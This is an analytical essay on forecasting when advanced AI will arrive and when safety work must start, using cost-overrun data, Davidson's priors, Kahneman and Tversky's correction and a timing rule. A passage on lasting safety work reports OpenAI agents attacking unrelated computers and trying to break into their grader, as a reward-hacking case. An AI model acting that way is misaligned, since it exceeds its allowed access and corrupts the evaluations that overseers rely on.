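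Rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, and cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that if poor data and models were to blame, the errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. Outsiders often can't tell whether optimism or deliberate misstatement explains a particular forecast, including the dates that heads of AI companies give. Reference class forecasting can correct for both, because it uses only past forecasts and their outcomes.

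### The long tail in IT projects

Software is closer to AI than railways are, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues have collected data on thousands of IT projects. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) studied 1,355 public-sector projects that lasted almost three years on average. The typical project stayed within budget but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% went more than 25% over budget, and the typical project in that group cost 130% more than planned and took 41% longer. In an earlier sample of 1,471 projects, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found that the worst sixth went over budget by 200% on average and over schedule by almost 70%.

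A larger study covered 4,677 projects with both an estimated and an actual cost. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, divided the actual cost by the estimate and found a median of 1.0 but a mean of 1.8, because a few projects had enormous overruns. The worst was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. They also cite a study by Little of 106 software projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as planned.

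The large overruns follow a power law, which means that they become rarer as they get bigger, but much more slowly than under a bell curve. Among projects whose ratio is above a threshold x₀, the share with a ratio above x is

(x / x₀)^−(α − 1)

where a smaller α means a longer tail. For costs, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found x₀ = 2 and α = 2.3. For the 962 projects with data on schedules, they found x₀ = 1.08 and α = 3.3. The formula then gives these shares:

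| Ratio of actual to planned | Share above it, among projects that cost more than twice the estimate | Share above it, among projects that ran more than 8% late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 24% |
| 4 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.6% |

The true tails are probably longer. The sample leaves out cancelled projects, and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part. Firms that keep good records and share them may also run their projects better than most.

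Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns occur because the parts of a system depend on one another. They simulated projects with 300 components, in which problems in one component spread to those connected to it. The total costs followed a curve similar to that of real overruns. An automated AI researcher would also need many connected abilities, so one weak ability could delay the whole system.

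AI developers can fairly say that nobody has built anything like their systems before. But Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that IT projects were three times as likely to end up among the worst overruns when the people working on them described them as unique. Perhaps some of those projects really were unusual. If so, novelty is a reason to expect a wider range of outcomes, but it doesn't justify ignoring other projects.

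### Overrun ratios from the history of AI

Applying Flyvbjerg's second step to AI requires forecasts whose length is known and whose result is at least partly known. Five cases from AI's history give the following ratios.

| Forecast | Time forecast | Time taken | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 39.5 years | About 4 |
| Fifth Generation project, 1982: 100 million inferences a second | About 10 years | About 10 years | About 1 |
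| Lenat, on a schedule from 1984: Cyc learns mostly on its own | 10 years | More than 38 years, unresolved | Above 3.8 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of the code | 4.5 months as a best guess | Probably 9 to 15 months | 2 to 3.3 |
| OpenAI, 2025: an automated research intern | 11 months | 10 months, by OpenAI's measurements | About 1 |

Several of these ratios depend on judgement. The Fifth Generation forecast is a miss if the target was the top of its range, 1 billion inferences a second. The ratio for the intern is already 1.2 and still rising if the system must finish a three-day task without help to count. The figure for code is Greenblatt's estimate.

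The average depends heavily on Cyc, whose outcome is unresolved. Without Cyc, and with 2.5 for the forecast about code, the average ratio is (4 + 1 + 2.5 + 1) / 4, or about 2.1. Cyc's ratio is at least 3.8, so including it raises the average to about 2.5 or more. If Cyc never learns mostly on its own, neither its ratio nor the average is finite. The median is more useful here because Cyc's ratio is already above 2.5, so the median stays at 2.5 however high that ratio goes.

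With a larger sample, a forecaster can use survival analysis, a method from medical trials in which some patients are still alive when the trial ends. An unresolved forecast counts as "not yet" up to the ratio it has reached, then drops out of the calculation, so the forecaster can use what is known about it without guessing when it will resolve.

Even with the right method, five cases give only a rough spread. If they were a random sample, there would be about a 94% chance (1 − 2 × (1/2)^5) that the median ratio for all such forecasts lay between the smallest and largest of the five, which are 1 and at least 4. But the sample isn't random, because people remember the most striking forecasts.

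Four more cases widen the spread. The ratio is about 5 for Musk's forecast of complete autonomy, 1.3 for Legg's of proto-AGI, above 1.5 for Markram's of a brain simulation, and 0.25 for OpenAI's of more significant discoveries. Survival analysis of all nine cases still gives a median of 2.5, but the range now runs from a quarter of the forecast time to at least five times that. Using a larger existing collection wouldn't necessarily help. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection of 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

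### OpenAI's date for an automated researcher

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI announced its goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which was then 29 months away (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Altman presented the date as a goal that the company might miss. But The Information called the dates given by Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expects, so it seems fair to treat March 2028 as a weak forecast.

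| Overrun ratio | Time from the announcement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 months | March 2028 |
| 2 | 58 months | August 2030 |
| 4 | 116 months | June 2035 |

Just over 13 of those months had passed by early December 2026, so the ratio of actual to forecast time can no longer be below about 0.46. The scientific discoveries the company forecast came in a quarter of the forecast time, and an error that large in the same direction is no longer possible here.

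The result depends heavily on the starting date. In September 2026 OpenAI repeated the forecast date and reported "strong progress" towards it. If this is treated as a new forecast, the interval to multiply is less than 19 months, and ratios of 2 and 4 give October 2029 and November 2032. The second date is more than two and a half years earlier than the table's date for a ratio of 4.

What counts as success also matters. OpenAI's description allows for human supervision, but Harvey took the announcement to mean an AI that handles entire research projects by itself, and Fortune (2026) describes one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI could meet its own description in 2028 but take years longer to meet the other two.

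Multiplying by a ratio gives a project no credit for being in better shape than most. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure does, because the forecaster makes an estimate for the particular case and then moves it towards the average of the class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such estimates and the actual results. If ρ is 0, the class average is the best guess, and if ρ is 1, the forecaster's estimate needs no correction. Kahneman and Tversky suggest a rough way to find ρ when there are no records. The forecaster judges how often people can correctly pick the larger of two outcomes, doubles that proportion and subtracts 1.

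Suppose OpenAI's staff expect to finish on time, a ratio of 1, and the class average is 2.5. If such people can tell which of two AI projects will overrun more only 60% of the time, ρ is 0.2 and the corrected ratio is

2.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 2.5) = 2.2

which gives February 2031. If they can tell 80% of the time, ρ is 0.6, the ratio is 1.6 and the date is September 2029. Nobody seems to have measured how well AI developers can do this. Kahneman and Tversky also warned that they had not tested their procedure systematically.

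Any of these dates needs a wide range around it. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but typically more than a quarter of the answers fell outside them. A company's "pessimistic" date may therefore be no more reliable than the students' worst-case dates were.

### Which past cases are similar enough

Someone who dislikes a corrected date can often get one they prefer by choosing a different reference class. An online essay, *Planning Fallacy*, calls the outside view fairly reliable for work "broadly similar" to past projects, but people can disagree about what counts as similar. Kahneman and Tversky noted the same difficulty in predicting a book's sales. The most natural comparison is with other books by the same author, but there may be too few of them. Using all novels provides plenty of data but groups together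 very different books.

OpenAI's automated researcher could plausibly belong to at least four reference classes. One is ambitious goals that scientific fields have pursued. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) lists 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years.

| Class | What it suggests | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Failed AI programmes | A ratio above 3.8, going by Cyc | 2035 or later, or never |
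| Software projects | A ratio of 1.24 for a typical public-sector project, or 2 in Little's sample | October 2028 or August 2030 |
| Ambitious research goals | 75 years from the start of the field | 2031, counting from 1956 |
| Recent AI forecasts only | A ratio of 1 to 3, the range Todd suggested for company leaders | March 2028 to January 2033 |

A reference class of AI programmes chosen because they failed guarantees a forecast of failure. A fair forecaster would select projects by something known at the start, such as a promise that the machine would soon improve itself, and would include any successes. The forecaster would still need a reason to think that OpenAI faces the same problem as Lenat and Markram, who did not know how far they had to go. OpenAI partly does, since nobody knows how well an AI must plan before it can replace a researcher. But OpenAI can measure how often its agents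 finish research tasks, and it reported that their success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. Cyc's published figures from its first 17 years showed no comparable sign of progress.

The case for using software projects is strongest if most of the remaining work is engineering. Software projects offer far more data than the other classes, but many of them install or adapt technology that already works, whereas an automated researcher may require new discoveries. Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky's partial solution is to compare overruns instead of total times or costs, because overruns measure how realistic the planners were, and projects in different technologies may have little else in common.

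The choice between software projects and older AI forecasts matters most for long delays. Among the software projects that ran more than 8% late, about 5% took over four times as long as planned. Two of the five AI forecasts have ratios near or above 4. A planner can almost ignore the possibility that the automated researcher arrives after mid-2035 if software projects are the right comparison, but has to take it seriously if the older AI forecasts are.

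**Ambitious research goals.** This class makes sense if the automated researcher still depends on basic scientific discoveries. But Davidson's list contains only goals that people reached, so 75 years is too short an estimate for all such goals. The starting date is also debatable. Davidson considers 2000 as an alternative to 1956 because computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, and this would move the end of the 75 years to 2075.

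Using only recent AI forecasts requires a reason to believe that forecasting has changed. One reason is that companies now extend measured trends in their existing systems, which Simon and Lenat could not do. But most of the recent forecasts that have resolved covered a year or less. OpenAI's covers 29 months, so its outcome could also depend on methods that nobody had invented when OpenAI made it.

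Armstrong and colleagues complain that people who take an outside view rarely explain why their cases belong together. They propose asking whether the pattern would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. For example, Robin Hanson had used the timing of past transformations, including farming and industry, to predict when the next would come. Armstrong and colleagues reply that industry might have started much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves, which would have changed the prediction. The AI ratios do badly on this test, since the chess ratio would probably have been higher if IBM had never paid for Deep Blue. The IT figures do better, because no single decision could have changed the results of thousands of projects.

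Recent AI forecasts and software schedules seem the closest matches to a company's dated goal for its own systems. Based on these, a ratio between 1 and 2 is a reasonable central range, which puts the date between March 2028 and August 2030. The older AI programmes are less similar, but they are a good reason not to dismiss the mid-2030s.

### Forecasting AGI from years without success

Unlike overrun ratios, which correct a date given by a developer, Davidson's method needs no such date to estimate when AGI will arrive. He wrote his study for Open Philanthropy and defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He then asks how likely that person should think AGI is to arrive in the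 years ahead.

The mathematician Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how often it has risen before. Applied to AI, his rule gives a 1 / (m + 2) chance of success in the next year after m years of failure. At the end of 2020, after 64 years, it gave a 1/66 chance for the next year and about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which are unreasonably high for such an ambitious project.

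Davidson replaces the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, f, which he estimates from reference classes. The result is "semi-informative" because it uses some general knowledge about hard projects but nothing about the state of AI. After m years without success, the chance for the next year is 1 / (1/f + m), so each failure lowers it slightly. Multiplying together the chances of failing in each of the next n years, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the chance of success within those years:

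n / (1/f − 1 + m + n)

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. With m = 64 and n = 16, the chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 is

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16 / 379 ≈ 4.2%

The main uncertainty is f. Davidson considers the record of ambitious research fields the most relevant evidence, and from it he derives a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. He also uses a study of notable mathematical conjectures, in which an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, though he doubts that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036.

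Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as one attempt, a decade of rapid growth contains many more attempts than a decade of slow growth. This raises the central estimate for 2036 to 8%, and counting computing power instead raises it to 15%. After weighing the different versions and allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%.

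Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains Davidson's model as a series of trials, each of which may or may not produce AGI. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the model useless. This overstates the problem. Davidson argues that the formula can describe uncertainty about how long AGI will take even if research doesn't consist of separate trials, and he found that models with several necessary steps gave similar answers after a few decades. But the commenter is right that nobody can observe the first-trial probability, f.

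Ignoring present abilities is a bigger weakness, and it has become much more serious since 2021. At the end of 2026, m is 70 and only ten years remain until the end of 2036. With the same f, the chance of AGI by then is

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10 / 379 ≈ 2.6%

The estimate has fallen by more than a third over six years, even though AI systems learned in that time to write most of the code at leading companies and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It fell because this version of the model accounts only for the fact that AGI did not arrive in those years, and not for what AI systems became able to do. Davidson listed this omission as a weakness. He thought it made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems at the time were nowhere near AGI, but in 2026 it probably makes them too low.

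The Riemann hypothesis shows how badly such a method can miss a change of this kind. At a rate of 1 in 170 a year, the hypothesis had about a 0.6% chance of being proved in 2026, or less if the previous 166 years without a proof count as evidence against one. That proof alone could have been luck, but AI also settled other long-standing problems that year, and a forecaster who had followed its progress in mathematics would have had good reason to raise the estimate.

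Davidson meant his result as a starting point that people would adjust for other evidence. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 is 2/371, or about 0.5%. To raise that to the even odds that Legg long gave for that year, today's AI abilities would have to be about 185 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as they would be if it isn't. With Davidson's optimistic value of 1/50 for f, they would have to be about 60 times as likely. Legg's "minimal AGI" is an easier target than Davidson's, so the adjustment actually needed is somewhat smaller. With either value of f, the forecast depends much more on how strong one thinks the present evidence is than on the reference class behind f.

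## When safety work has to start

The lead time of safety work is the time from its start until people can use it. Recent AI forecasts and software schedules suggest that OpenAI's automated researcher will arrive between March 2028 and August 2030. A safety programme with a four-year lead time that began in December 2026 would not be ready until December 2030, after the end of that range. Such a programme should therefore start now, whichever end of the range is right.

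### The timing rule

Nobody knows the arrival date, so a safety team first has to decide how large a chance of being late it will accept. If it accepts 10%, it has to finish by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the dangerous ability has already arrived:

latest start = 10% arrival date − lead time

Forecasters usually give a median date, by which they think a capability has a 50% chance of arriving. A safety team that aims to finish by that date has a 50% chance of being late, which is far too high if its work is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

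Suppose the wait from today follows a log-normal distribution, the lopsided curve that Shane Legg used for AGI, with a median of m = 5 years and a spread of σ = 0.9 in log units. This gives about a two-thirds chance that the wait is between 2 and 12 years. On a bell curve, 10% of cases lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so the 10% point is

m × e^(−1.28σ) = 5 × e^(−1.15) ≈ 1.6 years

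The 10% point is about 1.6 years away, so a four-year programme would have had to start 2.4 years ago to finish by then. A planner who thinks developers are too optimistic might double the median from five years to ten. That also doubles the 10% point, but only to about 3.2 years, which is still too soon for a four-year programme starting now.

| Lead time | Latest start if the median is 5 years | Latest start if the median is 10 years | Chance of being late if work starts today (median 5 / median 10) |
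|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | In 7 months | In 2.2 years | 4% / 0.5% |
| 2 years | 5 months ago | In 1.2 years | 15% / 4% |
| 4 years | 2.4 years ago | 10 months ago | 40% / 15% |
| 8 years | 6.4 years ago | 4.8 years ago | 70% / 40% |

The correction changes whether to start today only for work that takes between 1.6 and 3.2 years. Suppose a company needs two years to rebuild its data centres so that nobody can steal a model. It should start now if the median is five years, but it can wait about 14 months if the median is ten. Waiting may be sensible if better security hardware is on the way. The four-year programme should start today with either median, although the correction cuts its estimated chance of being late from 40% to 15%.

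Doubling the median also assumes that two is exactly the right correction. If the true factor could easily be anywhere from 1 to 4 (a spread of 0.7 in log units), the total spread is √(0.9² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.14 and the 10% point falls from 3.2 years to 2.3. Extra uncertainty means safety work has to start sooner, although people often treat it as a reason to wait. With a median of five years and a spread of only 0.3, the 10% point would be 3.4 years away, later than the 3.2 years for a median of ten and a spread of 0.9.

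### Two forecasters who disagree about the median

Real forecasts have even wider spreads than this example. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord compares his own forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord forecast "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years.

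In both forecasts, the wait until the 10% point is about a quarter of the wait until the median, compared with almost a third in the worked example. To finish by the 10% point, a four-year programme would have had to start in early 2023 under Kokotajlo's forecast and in early 2025 under Ord's. Although their medians were eight years apart, both start dates had passed before the essay appeared.

Ord compares the problem to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

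Work that can't meet the 10% limit may still be worth doing. In the copy of his essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A four-year programme with a 40% chance of being late may likewise be worth doing. But a society that needs the programme's results to avoid a disaster can't accept those odds, and has to look for ways to finish sooner or delay the danger.

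### Safety plans run late too

When safety researchers estimate how much lead time they need, they are forecasting their own work. OpenAI made a prominent forecast of this kind in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The goal was to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. Alignment here means getting AI far more capable than people to do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then use a great deal of computing power to run it on the remaining problems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It called the goal extremely ambitious and said it was optimistic but could not guarantee success, so the four years was more a target than a forecast.

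The programme lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never supplied the promised share. Before it was dissolved, the team had published some research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI still works on alignment.

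This four-year forecast, like Ben Goertzel's ten-year one, depended on resources that apparently never came in full, so it is poor evidence about whether four years would have been enough. It is better evidence that a sponsor may abandon the work, a risk that planners will miss if they look only at how late finished projects ran.

The original deadline is July 2027. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project's members do not think researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. If they are right, the whole field will miss that deadline too.

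Nobody seems to have collected overrun ratios for safety programmes, but there is no obvious reason to think safety researchers avoid the planning fallacy. If they overran by as much as the psychology students did with their theses, a four-year programme would take about 6.4 years. Correcting the arrival date but not the lead time therefore underestimates how late the work is starting. In the worked example, the four-year programme starts ten months late if only the median wait is doubled. If the lead time is doubled as well, it starts 4.8 years late, twice the original 2.4, and the chance of failing to finish in time rises from 15% back to 40%.

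### Waiting for a clear sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will be no moment when AGI is visibly close, which is when some people, given all this uncertainty, think serious safety work should start. His argument begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three never reported it. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People were looking to one another to see whether alarm was acceptable. A fire alarm removes this doubt because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be more like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

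He also argued that builders' confidence can't serve as an alarm. When experts say something is decades away, they often mean they don't see how to do it with their present tools, and that feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Timing depends on what the best-informed people in the leading project know, so everyone else is likely to notice even later. In his view, even the builders can rarely forecast it confidently more than a year or two ahead.

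His main examples are Wilbur Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi. Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he oversaw the first one in 1942. Both stories have a basis, but neither comes from a document written at the time.

Quotewise and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)* both give Wright's remark without a source. People usually trace it to a 1908 speech in Paris, seven years after the conversation it describes. In another account, Wilbur recalled predicting that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. According to the biographer Fred C. Kelly, Wilbur said on the way home from the 1901 glider tests that he didn't think man would fly in a thousand years. The versions agree only that he was pessimistic shortly before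 he succeeded. Orville later explained that the tests had shown their predecessors' work to be unreliable, which meant that the brothers needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible. They gained that knowledge within about 28 months of the tests.

Fermi's figure seems to come from a story his colleague Leo Szilard told later. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent isn't remote if it means people may die of it. Fermi was probably overconfident, but he had given a usable probability, and Rabi drew the right conclusion from it. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had estimated in 1940 that nuclear power was fifty years away, but he admitted he had lost the reference, so that claim is best left out.

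Neither remark can be scored by the standard of Armstrong and colleagues, who use only words written at the time. The examples are also selected. Simon and Lenat were just as confident that their machines would come soon, and those machines did not arrive. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, and claims only that a builder who says "decades" gives little information about whether the wait will be long.

The answers he got from a panel of prominent AI researchers are stronger evidence because they did not depend on hindsight. Most of the panel had agreed that AGI was very far off, so he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named pronoun puzzles like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators. The second researcher expected scores on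 the puzzles to stay below 80 to 90%. That forecast seems to have held, but only just, because systems reached about 90% in 2019.

Events have since contradicted part of Yudkowsky's argument. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end. But in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that companies must slow down. The disagreement Yudkowsky predicted has still lasted, as METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded some forecasters and not others.

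Whether it makes sense to wait for a warning sign before starting safety work also depends on how much notice the sign would give. A team that waits can finish only work that takes less time than the notice allows before the danger arrives. Small training runs can give a company a few months' notice of some abilities in its next model. That may be enough time to adapt an existing filter, but not to complete a four-year research programme.

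### The case for starting later

The best argument against starting early is that researchers may spend years on the wrong problem. Ord calls this nearsightedness in the 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Someone who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer may discover that another risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

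Ord still favoured starting some work early, because it is more valuable then. Changing a field's direction brings larger benefits the sooner it happens, and a skill acquired early is useful for longer. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of their work later. Ord also noted that some research has to go through many stages in order, like building a skyscraper floor by floor, so extra staff at the end can't make up for a late start. He was least sure about this last effect, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

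Ord based his timing on medians from a survey of 174 experts, which put human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 for a group of leading researchers. He concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But a forecast with a median of 26 years and a spread of 0.9 gives a 10% chance of human-level AI within about eight years, or by 2022. To meet a 10% limit, any specific research with a lead time longer than eight years had to start in 2014, even if most of it was likely to be wasted.

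Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, answered Ord by dividing the future in two. AI might come "soon", within 20 years, or "later", in the following 50. People living later could work on the later case, but only those already working could prepare for the early one. He also assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. If one problem will eventually receive ten times as much work as another, an extra hour on it then does a tenth as much good. His first model multiplies three ratios, each comparing the soon case with the later one, except that the last is inverted:

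value of soon work / value of later work = probability ratio × relevance ratio × (later effort / soon effort)

The relevance ratio allows for nearsightedness, meaning that researchers have a better idea of what will be useful if AI comes soon. Median estimates from his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. By these estimates, an extra hour spent preparing for AI that comes soon was about three times as valuable as one spent preparing for AI that comes later, even though AI was much less likely to come soon.

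His second model assumes that today's work attracts more work, so both efforts grow exponentially. The first ratio stays the same, and the ratio of past work on the two problems, with a median estimate of 3, replaces the other two. The result is 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which means later work is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models. He tentatively concluded that the field should do more about AI arriving soon.

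Both results depend on a few personal guesses. Combining the lowest guesses in the first model gives about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The probability ratio is also out of date. "Soon" meant by 2035, and even Ord's 2026 forecast, which has a fairly long timeline, implies that arrival by then is about as likely as arrival in the 50 years after. If that ratio is 1 and the others stay the same, the models give 15 and 3, so both favour work on the early case.

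Amodei has since applied the argument about wrong systems to language models. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks present models teach researchers a great deal and that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. This is a good reason to do experiments on deceptive agents once they exist, but a weaker reason to have left everything else until then, since the people and tools for those experiments take years to prepare.

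### Work that keeps its value

Early safety work is most likely to lose its value when it depends on the details of a particular system. According to his project summary in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), Cotton-Barratt did not expect future systems to use that year's architectures, which he thought might favour building long-term research ability. He was right about the architectures, as researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the following year.

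However, a description of a problem can still apply after the systems that first illustrated it are obsolete. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, described reward hacking, where a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, he described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. The 2016 paper could not have provided a fix for those agents, but it had identified this kind of failure.

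Some methods have also lasted. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two attempts looked better. Companies later used the same approach to make chatbots helpful. Not all early methods carried over, and it would have been hard to predict in 2017 which ones would.

Money, trained researchers and political influence keep their value better because people can move them to whatever problem turns out to matter. Ord recalls that he did not know what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met about ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want to hire them. Institutions for inspecting companies also stay useful, because a government office that can test models, or an outside evaluator with an employee's access to a company, can do its job whatever architecture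 comes next. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants both in law. Legislation and recruitment can take years, so it is better to start them before a dangerous model exists.

Protecting model weights, the numbers that define a trained model, also depends little on the model's design. A thief can copy the weights whether or not anyone understands how the model reasons.

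### Moving the arrival date

If the latest start date for safety work has passed, a company can try to delay the danger. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that it is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

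Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and new methods will be ready when the run starts. Six weeks may still be a large commercial sacrifice, as Amodei suggests, and may be long enough to fix particular weaknesses in the security around one model, but it barely helps a safety programme that needs years.

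Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) explains that such a wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable.

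| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the start of very rapid AI-driven progress (Larsen and Dean) |

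These estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published theirs on the Project's blog. The model's developers had also sharply shortened their forecasts just weeks before. The order of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

In the worked example with a five-year median, the four-year programme is 2.4 years behind, so a one-year slowdown would still leave it 1.4 years short. With a ten-year median, it is ten months behind, and a one-year slowdown would be enough. Correcting for developers' optimism can therefore change whether a proposed slowdown looks long enough, even where it doesn't change when work should start.

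Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much lead time safety work needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that companies can make the risks very small with the right choices and that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks this would take many years of slowing down, which would require an agreement with China. Neither essay lists the remaining safety problems and how long each should take, so an outsider can't tell whose estimate is better.

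Tying limits on AI development to safety progress would partly avoid the need for a date. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) quote a suggestion by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that developers agree not to pass certain limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". If every developer kept to the limits, a late safety programme would delay the next generation of models rather than leave people unprotected. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because a company could find ways around a limit based on how well its models predict text. The milestone would also need criteria for judging whether it had been met, or companies under pressure could simply declare that it had.

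### Shortening the lead time

AI agents may shorten four-year programmes by doing part of the safety research. Superalignment's plan relied on this, and AI companies still hope to speed up safety research this way, though Lifland calls their plans nebulous.

Agents probably help most with faults that someone has already defined and can measure, because they can try many fixes and check which ones work. Nobody yet has a good measure of whether a superintelligent system is aligned, and a choice between two lines of research is also hard to check automatically.

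The part that agents can't speed up soon determines the total. If they make a fraction w of a programme k times as fast, a lead time of L years becomes

L × (1 − w + w / k)

If agents do half of a four-year programme ten times as fast, the programme takes 4 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 2.2 years. That is too long for the 10% point of 1.6 years, but a year shorter than the corrected 10% point of 3.2 years. However fast the agents are, the programme would take at least two years unless they also did some of the other half.

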